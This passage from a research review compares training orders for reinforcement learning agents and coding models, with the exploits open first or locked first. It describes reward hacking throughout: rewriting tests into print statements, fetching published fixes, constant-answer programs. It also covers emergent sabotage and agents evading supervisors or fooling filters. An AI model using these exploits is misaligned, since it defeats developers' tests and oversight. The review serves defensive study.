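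The result is less alarming because the final pass rate, in the last column, was 0% in four of the five simulations. The patches had apparently stopped the exploits from earning any reward in those runs, though the model still proposed them. The model could keep proposing an exploit even if it isn't especially hard to unlearn, because here too the policy learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets zero reward.

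The design of the reward probably matters too. A valid plan earned extra reward if it beat the best score so far, which encouraged the model to keep searching for new strategies. In many coding tasks, a correct solution already earns full reward, so the pressure to keep searching should be weaker. The evidence that old exploits survived comes from the content of the plans. The researchers did not remove the patches at the end of the experiment and measure how long the exploits took to return.

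Liu and colleagues multiplied the point deductions for bad outcomes by up to 20. This delayed the first successful loophole but had only a limited effect on how many known loopholes the model eventually found. The deductions applied to consequences such as losing an account, so a plan that exploited the rules without triggering those consequences lost no extra points. In the coding experiments, by contrast, a monitor was meant to penalize the exploit itself.

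Repeated patching can also fail because the policy finds a new exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives an example with a reward model, a neural network that learns to score answers. The researchers used exploits collected from training to make about 15,000 new training examples, added them to the original 30,000, and retrained the reward model. When they trained a policy against the retrained model, the policy's reward kept rising, while its score on a separate evaluation rose and then fell, as it had before the retraining.

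That is a different problem from remembering an old exploit. A policy that had never cheated could also find the weaknesses left in the new reward model, so the result counts against relying on patches but doesn't favour a constrained start. The switch experiment is more informative about memory because the researchers reopened the same loopholes.

### When hacking stops and comes back by itself

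Exploitation can also fall and return while the loophole stays open. When Wu and Tang gave their models write access during training, they saw the same pattern in both models across five random seeds:

1. For about the first 10 steps, many attempts rewrote the tests. But the new tests still contained real checks, and the models' own solutions failed them.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. On medium and hard problems, they rarely succeeded.
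3. After about step 25, the models went back to rewriting the tests. This time they replaced the checks with print statements, which can't fail, and hacking took over.

At step 20, the model had stopped cheating only because cheating wasn't working, though a developer might conclude that it had given up cheating. A patch is also supposed to stop cheating by making it fail. The experiment shows that a falling hack rate can precede more effective hacking. It doesn't show that an exploit survives being closed, because it didn't include a patch.

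Whether hacking returned depended on how much reward the models could get by solving problems correctly. On a mix of easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never resumed hacking. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer problems, did resume it. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, testing limits from 50 down to 10 out of 256 attempts. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking returned in both models.

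This suggests that permissive-first training could be safer if, after closing the loophole, the developer kept training until the model earned plenty of reward honestly, instead of stopping as soon as the hack rate was low. Cheating would then add less reward if another loophole opened later. In the switch experiment, however, about half of the attempts honestly passed both sets of tests by the time the proxy was restored, and hacking still came back within 22 steps. Honest skill may need to be much higher than that to help, or it may only delay the return of hacking.

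Wu and Tang suggest that honest practice in the second phase indirectly helped the models find a better way to cheat by teaching them what passable code looks like. If so, starting constrained would carry a similar risk, since it also makes the model a better programmer before the loophole opens. But the models could have found the print statements by chance, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

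In the same study, Wu and Tang found a direction in the models' activations that closely tracked hacking. When they suppressed that direction while the models generated their training attempts, the final hack rates were still 72.3% and 53.4%. When they instead reduced the reward for attempts that scored high on that direction, the final rates were 24.9% and 15.1%. The exploit could still earn reward during training under both methods.

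### What later safety training leaves behind

Before the switch experiment, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) had already studied whether later training removes learned exploits. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, they trained language models on a series of tasks with increasingly serious exploits, beginning with flattery. In a small share of trials, the finished models rewrote their own reward function without having been trained to do so. Retraining them not to exploit the earlier tasks made this less common but didn't eliminate it. Training against one exploit therefore partly carried over to another, but too little to rely on.

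MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about reward hacks and trained it on coding environments that Anthropic used in its own work. The model learned to hack and began to misbehave more widely, including by attempting sabotage. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. When this training used ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

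Using more varied prompts for the safety training worked better, so the narrow range of situations was at least part of the problem, and the result doesn't show that later training can never undo the damage. Preventing the hacking also worked, as did inoculation prompting. Training models on documents that explain hacking in advance seems less effective. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this didn't protect them from the wider misbehaviour.

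Dubiński and colleagues tested a simpler version of later safety training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also made it misbehave on unrelated questions. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. The misbehaviour almost disappeared under ordinary prompts. When the prompt asked for answers in a code-like format, it appeared in 0.41% of answers, about ten times the rate under ordinary prompts.

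A small amount of misbehaviour therefore remained. When the researchers instead mixed the two kinds of data, with insecure code making up only 20%, the model misbehaved in 22.3% of answers with the same code-like format. Finishing with good examples thus worked far better than mixing them in, which is some evidence for tightening at the end. But these experiments used fine-tuning on fixed examples and measured general misbehaviour, not exploits that earn reward. They also didn't test how quickly the model would misbehave again if the bad training resumed, which is where the model in the switch experiment did worst.

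### An analogy from pretraining

A related debate is whether developers should remove harmful material from a language model's pretraining text, or include some and train the model to behave well afterwards. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. This debate is only an analogy for the order of restrictions, because the studies below involve no loopholes or rewards for exploiting them.

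O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards, according to the paper, usually failed within several hundred. A rival method that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics after pretraining quickly stopped working, even when the fine-tuning text was harmless material from Wikipedia.

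This evidence suggests that teaching a model knowledge it never had is much harder than recovering knowledge that later training suppressed. That favours keeping the exploit out from the start. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. A coding agent that had never seen an exploit might likewise use one it read about in a project's files.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found support for the opposite approach. They trained models with one billion parameters on ordinary web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive posts. Before any adjustment, the model trained on 10% 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained on clean text, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a 100-point scale. But it also represented toxicity more distinctly in its activations, which made the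 behaviour easier to target. A mild adjustment to the activations lowered its score to 16.3 and the clean model's to 36.3.

The advantage depended on the method of removal. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the model that had seen toxic text scored 27.5 and the clean model 38.9. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the gap was less than two points. The adjustment to the activations also started to become less effective when more than 10% of the data was toxic. By analogy, a short permissive phase could make an exploit easier to identify and remove, but only with some removal methods. Li and colleagues didn't train the treated models on toxic text again, so their results don't show whether the improvement would last.

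O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. An exploit involves both, since the model has to know the trick and be inclined to use it. Many tricks are also simple enough for a capable programmer to work out. For example, ending a program early takes one line of code, and developers could hardly hide that from a coding model without making it worse at programming.

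## Does training under restrictions teach the policy to avoid the exploit?

Training with the tests locked never rewards a policy for editing them. The main objection to constrained-first training is that it usually never penalizes the policy for editing them either. When the tests are unlocked at the end, the policy's behaviour depends on how training changed the probability of the exploit, which nobody could observe while the tests were locked.

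### Why training leaves a masked action alone

A policy that chooses from a short list of actions usually gives each action a score. It turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose the policy picks an action and earns a reward of G. The basic policy-gradient update then changes each action's score as follows:

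- chosen action: + step size × G × (1 − its probability)
- every other action: − step size × G × its probability

A mask overwrites the forbidden action's score with a huge negative number before the softmax. The original score then has no effect on the probabilities, so its gradient is exactly zero.

In the four-action example from Huang and Ontañón, all scores start equal and the first action earns a reward of 1. Without a mask, the first score changes by +0.75 and each of the others by −0.25. With the third action masked, the changes are +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. If the masked action is an exploit, training therefore can't reinforce it, but it also doesn't lower the exploit's score when another action is rewarded.

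That small reduction matters in language models too. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained models on tasks where a familiar action sometimes stops working, and measured how readily they switched to another. When switching was rare in the text the models had learned from, reinforcement learning didn't discover it and made it rarer still. An exploit that a model could use but almost never does might fade in the same way, unless it is masked.

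One variant does change the masked score. It samples from the masked probabilities but computes the update from the unmasked ones, so each reward for honest work lowers the exploit's score a little. Huang and Ontañón tried this and got good returns, but the policy changed far more at each update, and on the largest map it took 49% of training to solve the task, against 18% with an ordinary mask. They didn't test what these agents did without the mask. The effect would also largely vanish if rewards were measured relative to the group's average, as in Lu and colleagues' work, because the increases and decreases would roughly cancel.

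### A worked example with three actions

Suppose an agent can work honestly for a reward of 0.6, exploit a loophole for 1.0, or idle for 0. All three scores start at zero.

In the constrained-first run, a mask blocks the exploit. Training raises the score for honest work to 2 and lowers the score for idling to −2, but leaves the exploit's score at 0.

The permissive-first run starts with the exploit available. Training brings the scores to −1 for honest work, 3 for the exploit and −2 for idling, so the agent exploits about 98% of the time. The developer notices and masks the exploit. Further training raises the score for honest work by 1.5 and lowers the score for idling by 1.5, but the exploit's score stays at 3.

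| | Honest | Exploit | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constrained-first:** scores | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Probability with the mask | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Probability once the mask is lifted | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| **Permissive-first:** scores | 0.5 | 3 | −3.5 |
| Probability with the mask | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Probability once the mask is lifted | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

The constrained start clearly does better when measured by how often the policy exploits with the mask off. The permissive-first policy does so nearly eight times as often as the constrained-first policy, even though the two behave identically with the mask on.

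The advantage doesn't last if training continues and the exploit still pays. Averaged over what the policy might do, an update changes each score by

step size × probability of the action × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

The constrained-first policy's average reward is 0.64 once the mask is off. With a step size of 1, the exploit's score rises by 0.12 × (1 − 0.64), or about 0.04, and the score for honest work falls by about 0.03. The exploit's probability goes from 11.7% to 12.5% after one update and passes 50% after 16. If the exploit gave no reward, the first update would lower its score by about 0.06.

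Longer masked training helps only by delaying the exploit. With scores of 4, 0 and −4, the exploit's probability is about 2% when the mask is removed and passes 50% after roughly 80 updates. When the starting probability is small, the delay is roughly inversely proportional to it.

These delays are not forecasts for language models. In the workshop benchmark on test overwriting, the model soon learned a trick that it had almost never tried before training, because relative scoring gives a rare success a large reward. In a neural network, a masked action's score can also drift because it depends on layers shared with the other actions. The example still shows why a low exploit rate just after unlocking is a poor predictor of what further training will do.

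### What agents do when the mask comes off

Huang and Ontañón trained agents with masks in a simple strategy game, then removed the masks. The agent had at most 200 steps to harvest resources and carry them to a base. It chose a unit to command by selecting its square on the map. Usually only two squares held a unit it could use, and the mask hid all the others.

With the mask, agents earned a return of 40 on every map size. The table shows how the same kind of agent did when evaluated without the mask, and how agents did when trained with a penalty for invalid actions instead.

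| Map | Return with the mask | Return once it is removed | Choices of an invalid unit per game, mask removed | Best return with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 | 40 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 | 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 | 1.0 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 | 0.5 |

The agents took many invalid actions once the mask was removed, as expected from the zero gradient, but their choices were far from random. On the largest map, a random choice of square is valid about once in 300 tries, yet the unmasked agent still got nearly half its former return. Training had raised the scores of the useful squares, which left less probability for everything else. The same effect keeps the exploit's probability at 12% instead of 33% in the worked example.

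Most of the penalised agents almost never chose an invalid unit, so they had learned the avoidance that masked agents lacked, but on maps of 10 × 10 and larger they hardly harvested anything. On the smallest map, a penalty of 1 per invalid action was the worst setting and produced a return of zero. So it isn't obvious that a developer should replace a mask with a penalty from the first step, because an agent that doesn't yet know the task may learn only what to avoid.

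Invalid actions in this game earned no reward, which limits the comparison with exploits. If Huang and Ontañón had continued training without the mask, the policy would probably have chosen invalid actions less often, whereas it would have used a rewarded exploit more often.

### Avoidance that spreads too far

Training without a mask can make an agent avoid an action even in situations it has never met. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) studied this as a problem in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, an agent can descend a staircase only when it stands on one, and everywhere else the action does nothing. An unmasked agent tries the action in the wrong places, learns that it is useless, and then avoids it on a staircase too.

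Their theorem concerns an action that is worse than some alternative in every situation the agent has visited, but valid in a situation s* that it hasn't reached. The policy starts with equal probabilities for its n actions. Each update lowers the action's score at s* by an amount κ, which depends on two things: how strongly training is pushing the action down in visited situations, and how similar s* looks to those situations in the network's last hidden layer. If K is the sum of these reductions, then

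probability of the action at s* ≤ e^(−K) / n

With 43 equally likely actions, each starts with a probability of about 0.023. If 500 updates each lowered an action's score by 0.01, the total reduction, K, would be 5 and the action's probability would be at most 0.00016. In the experiment, the probability of descending at a staircase fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. A bonus for varied behaviour keeps the probability above a minimum but doesn't prevent the decline. In masked agents, the probability stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

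Developers want this sort of spread when the behavior is an exploit. It suggests that an exploit that is available but never rewarded could become unlikely even on tasks outside the training set, which a mask can't achieve. A locked test folder can act as a mask or as an available but unrewarded exploit. If the agent can still issue the command and gets an error back, it wastes a step and can learn from that. If the editing tool has no way to name the folder, the agent learns nothing. The spread would do harm if the agent later has to write tests, since it might have learned to avoid that too.

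The theorem also helps explain why patching did so little for the model that Lu and colleagues trained. Hacking on the patched tasks stopped almost at once, which left training little hacking to discourage. The theorem assumes that the action starts out no more likely than any other. This assumption fits much better for a policy that has never learned the exploit than for one that already relies on it.

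Masks prevent the suppression of useful actions, but Zabounidis and colleagues found that masked agents can't tell where an action is valid. The agents' internal activations in valid and invalid situations stayed correlated at 0.8 or more. When the researchers removed the true masks, these agents scored −0.9 in Craftax, roughly what an agent gets for losing its health without achieving anything. Agents in the harvesting game coped better, probably because the usable units there are few and stay near the same place.

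Their remedy trains a classifier alongside the policy:

1. During training, the true mask controls which actions the agent can take.
2. An extra output for each action predicts whether the action is valid in the current situation. It learns from the true mask, and it shares most of its network with the policy.
3. Training gives more weight to errors that would change the policy's behaviour a lot. A mistake about an action the policy would never choose counts for little.
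4. After training, the classifier's predictions replace the true mask.

In Craftax, the best version scored 48.8 with true masks and 43.2 with predicted masks, a drop of about 11%. Zabounidis and colleagues describe the loss as 2% because they compare the 43.2 with the 43.9 scored by an agent trained without masks.

A developer could train a similar classifier to recognise forbidden edits to tests, for use where the original lock isn't available after training. But the classifier is another mask, and the policy itself may be as likely to attempt the exploit as before. The classifier also needs correct labels for the forbidden action, and if training continued while the exploit was still rewarded, the policy would gain reward from any forbidden edit that the classifier missed.

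### Switching off a shield

A shield blocks actions that could lead to unsafe states, and agents can come to depend on it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of removing a shield during training. The agents moved through six small grid worlds, seeing only part of their surroundings, and had to avoid hazards such as traps and patrolling robots. In one condition, the shield switched off after the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. In another, the probability of applying it fell gradually from 1 to 0.

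| Training condition | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield never removed | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual fading | 27 | 5 |

An episode could contain at most one violation, so the unshielded agents broke the rule in about 63% of their training episodes. Agents that lost the shield all at once later committed half as many violations as the unshielded agents, and agents whose shield was faded out committed almost none. The count during fading was low partly because the shield was still on much of the time, so the count afterwards is better evidence of what the agents learned.

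Carr and colleagues argue that fading the shield works because it exposes the agent to the penalty for unsafe actions. Whenever the shield doesn't apply, an unsafe action goes through and reduces the agent's reward, but most episodes still go well enough for the agent to keep learning the task. The agent therefore learns to avoid unsafe actions itself.

The same procedure could backfire with an exploit, because an agent that tries the exploit when the lock is off gets a reward. In the three-action example, suppose the lock applies at random with probability p, the agent can't tell in advance whether it is on, and a blocked attempt earns nothing. Trying the exploit then earns an average reward of 1 − p, compared with 0.6 for honest work. Training therefore discourages the exploit while the lock applies more than 40% of the time, and starts to encourage it below that threshold. On harder tasks,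 where honest work earns only 0.2, the threshold is 80%. A developer might do better to fade the lock partway than to fade it out completely, though Carr and colleagues tested only dangers that carried penalties.

Training under a shield can also produce a worse policy than training without one. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake. The agent won by eating its apples first or by making the other snake crash, and was penalized 100 points for losing. Some shields only blocked moves that risked a collision. Others, called informed shields, also subtracted 100 points for each blocked move. Each shield used either a strict or a loose blocking threshold. The table covers an agent whose rewards encouraged it to take risks by cutting off its opponent.

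| Training condition | Wins in 1,000 games, shield off | Wins in 1,000 games, shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield that only blocks | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, strict threshold | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, loose threshold | 741 | 925 |

All the shielded agents earned more during training than the unshielded one. After training, all four agents performed almost equally well with the shield on. With the shield off, the agent that had trained without it, and had learned from its many crashes, won clearly more games than the others.

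The penalties recovered less than half of the difference. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that an informed shield penalises a move that might lead to a crash several steps later, so the agent finds it harder to connect the penalty with the danger. An agent that crashes gets a much clearer signal. This is a reason to penalise a coding agent for editing the tests rather than for earlier steps that make the edit possible, such as opening the test file.

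The Snake result isn't evidence for permissive-first training against exploits, though, because a crash costs the agent the game, whereas an exploit earns reward.

### Blocking the action and penalising the attempt

The shields above failed to teach avoidance either because they gave no penalty or because the penalty was hard to learn from. SAILR, an algorithm that Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, introduced, is designed so that the finished policy is safe without any intervention. It needs a backup policy that is safe from the starting position, such as one that brakes a robot to a stop. Training then works like this:

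1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The program estimates the risk of disaster if the agent takes this action and the backup policy takes over afterwards. It subtracts the risk of letting the backup policy act straight away.
3. If the difference is below a threshold, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the backup policy takes control and keeps the robot safe. In the data that the agent learns from, the episode ends at that moment with a reward of −1.

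Ending the episode discourages the behavior more than a fixed penalty would, because the agent also loses all the reward it could still have collected. An informed shield in Snake instead subtracts points and lets the game continue.

Wagener and colleagues prove a limit on how unsafe the finished policy can be. With an accurate risk estimate and the strictest threshold,

risk without intervention ≤ risk of the backup policy + ε

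where ε is the amount by which the agent's total reward falls short of the best possible in the modified problem. If the backup policy fails 1% of the time and ε is 0.02, the finished agent fails at most 3% of the time. That is a demanding condition. Rewards can be as high as 1 per step, so with a typical discount factor of 0.99 the total can approach 100, and the agent would have to come within 0.02 of the best total. There is a price in performance too, which grows with how often the best policy would have triggered an intervention.

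The proof also requires the rule to leave at least one action open in every situation. If the rule blocks every action, the agent can't avoid the intervention, and it may do better by collecting reward before the penalty.

In one experiment, a simulated running robot earned reward for speed and had to keep one part of its body within a certain range of heights. Under a simple intervention rule based on the predicted height after the next action, the robot committed no violations in training but was "consistently unsafe in deployment". Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably intervened too late, when no safe action remained. Policies trained under rules that used predictions several steps ahead stayed safe without intervention, so the absence of violations in training did not show which policy was safe.

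Of the constrained-first methods covered here, this one comes closest to teaching avoidance of an exploit. A coding agent's attempt could end with a penalty as soon as it tries to edit the tests, before the edit earns any reward. In the three-action example, a reward of −1 for trying the exploit would lower the exploit's score from the first update. If the exploit's probability fell to 0.25% and idling had become negligible, the exploit would need about 500 updates to pass 50% once it started to earn reward, compared with 16 after masking alone. The method's guarantee covers only the finished policy, so it wouldn't apply to any of those updates. The method also depends on a rule that recognises the exploit, as did the penalties that Wong and colleagues tested.

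### Which agents notice that someone is changing their actions?

The learning algorithm also affects what an agent learns from a lock. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) analyse agents whose chosen actions may be replaced by a supervisor or filter. They extend the usual description of a reinforcement learning problem with a rule that gives the probability of each executed action for a given policy and situation. They then examine which policy each type of algorithm learns.

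Some algorithms, such as evolution strategies, search for the policy with the highest total reward. Evolution strategies try many variations of a policy and keep what scores well. The resulting policy is the best one for the environment with the modifications included, so if a lock reduces reward, the agent gains by getting around it. It might move to situations where the supervisor can't intervene, for example by disabling an off switch, or pick actions that don't trigger the filter. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier case in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter.

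Q-learning behaves differently. It estimates the long-term value of each action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action at every later step. In symbols,

Q(s, a) = reward(s, a) + γ × average over next situations s′ of the highest Q(s′, a′)

where γ is the discount factor. The rule for modifying actions appears nowhere in this equation, so it can't influence the solution. Given enough experience, the agent settles on the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. It has no incentive to evade the supervisor, but it also won't learn to protect itself from damage that changes its actions.

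Sarsa, a related algorithm, estimates the value of what the policy will do next. If that estimate uses the action the policy chose, the agent ignores modifications as Q-learning does, but if it uses the action actually carried out, the agent has a reason to steer towards situations with less interference.

Langlois and Everitt present indifference to modifications as useful for safety, and it is when the reward is sound. For example, an autonomous car shouldn't learn to rely on a supervisor who will be absent later. Indifference is a problem when the reward is flawed. The best policy without the lock is to use the exploit, because it earns 1.0 and honest work earns 0.6. If the lock blocked the exploit only some of the time, a Q-learning agent would discover the exploit's full value and keep trying it however often the lock intervened. If the lock never failed, the agent would never learn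 what the exploit is worth.

Training that scores a language model's whole attempts is probably closer to direct reward maximisation. If a restriction reliably blocks the exploit, such a model should learn to do the task honestly, but it is also rewarded for any way it finds around the restriction. Neither kind of agent learns that the exploit is unwanted, because the reward doesn't contain that information.

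### Forgetting a danger that no longer appears

An agent that has learned to avoid an action may still take it later. *Trial without Error* (2017) tested an approach in which a human overseer blocks every catastrophic action at first, and penalties later replace the blocking. The agent learned to avoid most catastrophes, but their rate settled at a low level and never reached zero.

Agents that stayed under the overseer's protection also kept attempting catastrophes. In the video game Pong, they made about one attempt every hundred games. This rate fell only when the researchers set the learning rate to zero, so that the network stopped changing. The paper attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Once an agent avoids a danger, its recent experience contains few examples of it, and updates based on other situations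 can gradually undo what the agent learned about avoiding it.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found the same cycle in Q-learning agents, which periodically returned to catastrophic states they had learned to avoid, even in toy problems. Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which learns to predict how likely a catastrophe is in the near future. Training subtracts a penalty based on this prediction, so the agent is still penalized for approaching danger even if no disaster has happened for a long time. With the fear model, agents solved environments they had previously failed to solve and improved on several Atari games.

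Under either order, if a developer penalises an exploit until it disappears and then trains for a long time on tasks where it never comes up, the policy's avoidance may fade. To prevent this, the developer could keep some tasks with the loophole open and the penalty active, or store old examples of the exploit and continue to train on them. A fear model needs such examples too. Permissive-first training produces plenty of them, but a policy that has always been trained with the exploit blocked has produced none.

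The evidence so far doesn't support relying on a policy to forget an exploit it learned in permissive training, even if the exploit goes unused for a long time. The coding model that Beigi and colleagues trained on gold reward soon went back to cheating once cheating was rewarded again. Masking removes even the pressure against the exploit that gold reward applies, and in the worked example the exploit's score stayed at 3 however long the masked phase lasted.

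### Does a conservative start make later hacking worse?

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the more conservatively a model trains at first, the more reward hacking it does later. This is a stronger criticism of constrained-first training than those discussed so far, which were at most that it gives no lasting protection.

The initial phase used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. A setting called β controls how closely the model must stay to its original behaviour. The researchers trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with β at 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each version on school-level maths problems, using three small reward models to provide the proxy reward. The gold measure was the share of correct answers.

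To measure hacking, they divided the proxy and gold rewards by their starting values and subtracted one from the other:

gap = proxy reward now / proxy reward at the start − gold reward now / gold reward at the start

The gap, summed over only the moments in the run when it was positive, came to 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, in order of increasing β. The proposed explanation is that a high β leaves the model with less varied answers, so later training has fewer ways to improve and exploits errors in the reward models instead.

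Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation with a p-value below 0.05, but three conditions can't produce a p-value that low. If β had no effect, the three totals would still come out in increasing order one time in six, which gives a p-value of about 0.17 at best. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that three values of β are too few to establish the shape of the relationship, but they are also too few to establish the ranking.

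The three versions also trained differently in the second phase, because a penalty proportional to β held each model close to its starting point. The most conservative model therefore had the strongest penalty, and the experiment can't separate the effects of that penalty and the conservative start.

The evidence for the explanation is no better. Entropy, which measures how varied a model's choices are, was between 0.81 and 0.82 in all three versions of the model before the second phase, and it rose slightly in the most conservative version during that phase. The paper's proof is meant to show that entropy falls as β rises, but the derivation in the appendix gives a rate of change that is zero or positive, which means that entropy rises or stays the same.

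The measure of hacking may also be unreliable. The gap was negative most of the time, and for the lowest β it fell to about −3 million, which makes sense only if the formula divided by something close to zero. For example, if the model got no answers right in the first measurement and 36% right later, the tiny number that the researchers add to avoid dividing by zero would produce a gap of about that size. After a first score of zero, any correct answers would make the gap hugely negative, and the total would leave those moments out. The least conservative model could have scored best on hacking for that reason alone.

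Even if this result were sound, it would apply only loosely to masks and locks. Having to stay close to an original model is a different restriction from losing access to the tests, and the second phase tightened the penalty for the conservative models instead of relaxing it. The idea deserves a better test that uses the same second-phase penalty for every model, repeats the run several times at each of many values of β, and reports accuracy alongside the proxy reward. Until someone runs that test, *Pessimism's Paradox* gives developers little reason to avoid a constrained start.

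## Can loopholes be found before training starts?

Constrained-first training assumes that developers know most of the exploits before training starts, while permissive-first training relies on the agent to reveal them. In three technical reports from October and November 2026, language model developers all describe closing the loopholes they can before training, watching for hacking, and then closing any others that turn up. They keep the existing restrictions in place, so in effect they start constrained and tighten further, which is neither of the two orders.

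### Attacking the environment before training

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, trained two models, largely on coding tasks. Many of these tasks ask the model to repair a bug in an old version of a public project. The project's maintainers fixed the bug long ago, so the model can pass the tests by finding their fix instead of working one out. Xiaomi's researchers saw several versions of this shortcut:

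- The model installed a newer release and read its code, in a task on the testing tool pytest.
- It downloaded a single corrected file, in a task on the astronomy library Astropy.
- It copied the project's whole current version, in a task on the plotting library Matplotlib.
- It looked up the history of the original bug report, in a task on the web framework Django.
- It checked which newer versions existed, as a first step towards copying from one, in a task on the documentation tool Sphinx.

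They then prepared the environments for the main run as follows:

1. They deleted leftover files that could reveal the solution, such as build logs and compiled code, and removed every later change from the project's version history.
2. They cut the environments off from the network and told the model not to retrieve existing solutions.
3. They set a separate hacking agent to work on the cleaned environments. It started from exploits seen in early experiments and also searched for new ones.
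4. They closed what it found and ran it again, until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

The hacking agent found many loopholes that had not appeared in training and that the cleaning had missed, and later rounds kept exposing more. So the designers' list was incomplete, even though they had already watched earlier models cheat. The hacking agent's starting examples also came from those models, so this constrained start depended on earlier, freer runs. This is close to the earlier suggestion of running a permissive trial and discarding the resulting policy.

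Xiaomi kept auditing during the main run because the policy might find shortcuts that the hacking agent had missed. When a grader confirmed that an attempt relied on an outside or leaked answer, the attempt received zero reward. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts for both models.

That rate is low, but each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so even 1% would mean 250 hacks per step. The grader's definition of a hack also probably leaves out wrong code that happens to pass weak tests. We can't attribute the low rate to the cleaning alone, because before reinforcement learning, Xiaomi trained the models on past hacks rewritten so that the model identifies its mistake and goes back to the task.

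### Writing rules from observed hacking

*IQuest-Q1* (2026), from IQuest Research, describes a coding model whose training relies more on rules that apply while the agent works. The developers base these rules on hacking they have observed. A program checks the agent's commands before they run and blocks those that would fetch an existing solution or hidden test material. The agent gets a message explaining why and can continue the task. The policy can learn from this that the forbidden action gains nothing, as it can from a locked folder that returns an error.

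After each attempt, an audit checks the commands, their outputs and the submitted solution for three main kinds of exploit: retrieving a leaked fix, reading hidden tests and modifying the scoring scripts. In bug-repair tasks, for example, the developers delete the later version history and block attempts to fetch the published fix. They exclude confirmed hacks from training, whereas Xiaomi keeps them with a reward of zero, which can discourage hacking. The *IQuest-Q1* reinforcement learning design also penalizes reward hacking.

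Rules based on past hacking always lag behind the agent, but one of ProgramBench's safeguards avoids this problem. In its tasks, the agent has to rebuild a program from its compiled version and its documentation. The developers create a fresh environment that contains only those two things, rather than taking the original project and deleting anything that might give the answer away. The source code isn't in the environment, so they don't have to predict how an agent would find it. A constrained start needs much less foresight if the designers can list what the task requires rather than everything that might go wrong.

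### What the agents found during the Avalon-M1 run

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a team of up to nine agents across 147 environments. They audited the environments before launch but still merged 305 fixes during the run, across 114 environment repositories, which hold the code that defines the tasks. Some of these fixes repaired crashes, broken tasks or grading errors rather than loopholes. The table shows the kinds of loophole they found, and an environment could have more than one.

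| Kind of loophole | Environments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answers leaked in feedback | 60 | After a failed attempt, the environment listed every hidden test by name |
| Solution left within reach | 14 | One version-control command restored the code from before the bug |
| Passing the work to existing software | 15 | A database server supposedly written in Rust just launched one written in Python |
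| Lookup tables | 2 | A C compiler stored the right outputs for the public test programs |
| Constant answers | 16 | An interpreter that printed "error" for every program got 75% of the best honest score |
| Badly designed reward | 11 | The reward grew with the number of tool calls |

The researchers first found many of these kinds of loopholes by examining the agents' attempts rather than by reviewing code. Every one to three days, they examined between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts. They searched for suspicious commands and for large clusters of attempts with exactly the same score, which usually meant that a constant answer was earning reward. They also rebuilt the three highest-scoring pieces of work in each environment and checked what they did.

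Better preparation could have caught some of these loopholes. Before training, a developer can run a program that always gives the same answer and check that it scores about zero, as Zarov and colleagues now recommend. The most common problem by far, answers leaked in feedback, comes from ordinary programming mistakes that a careful inspection could find.

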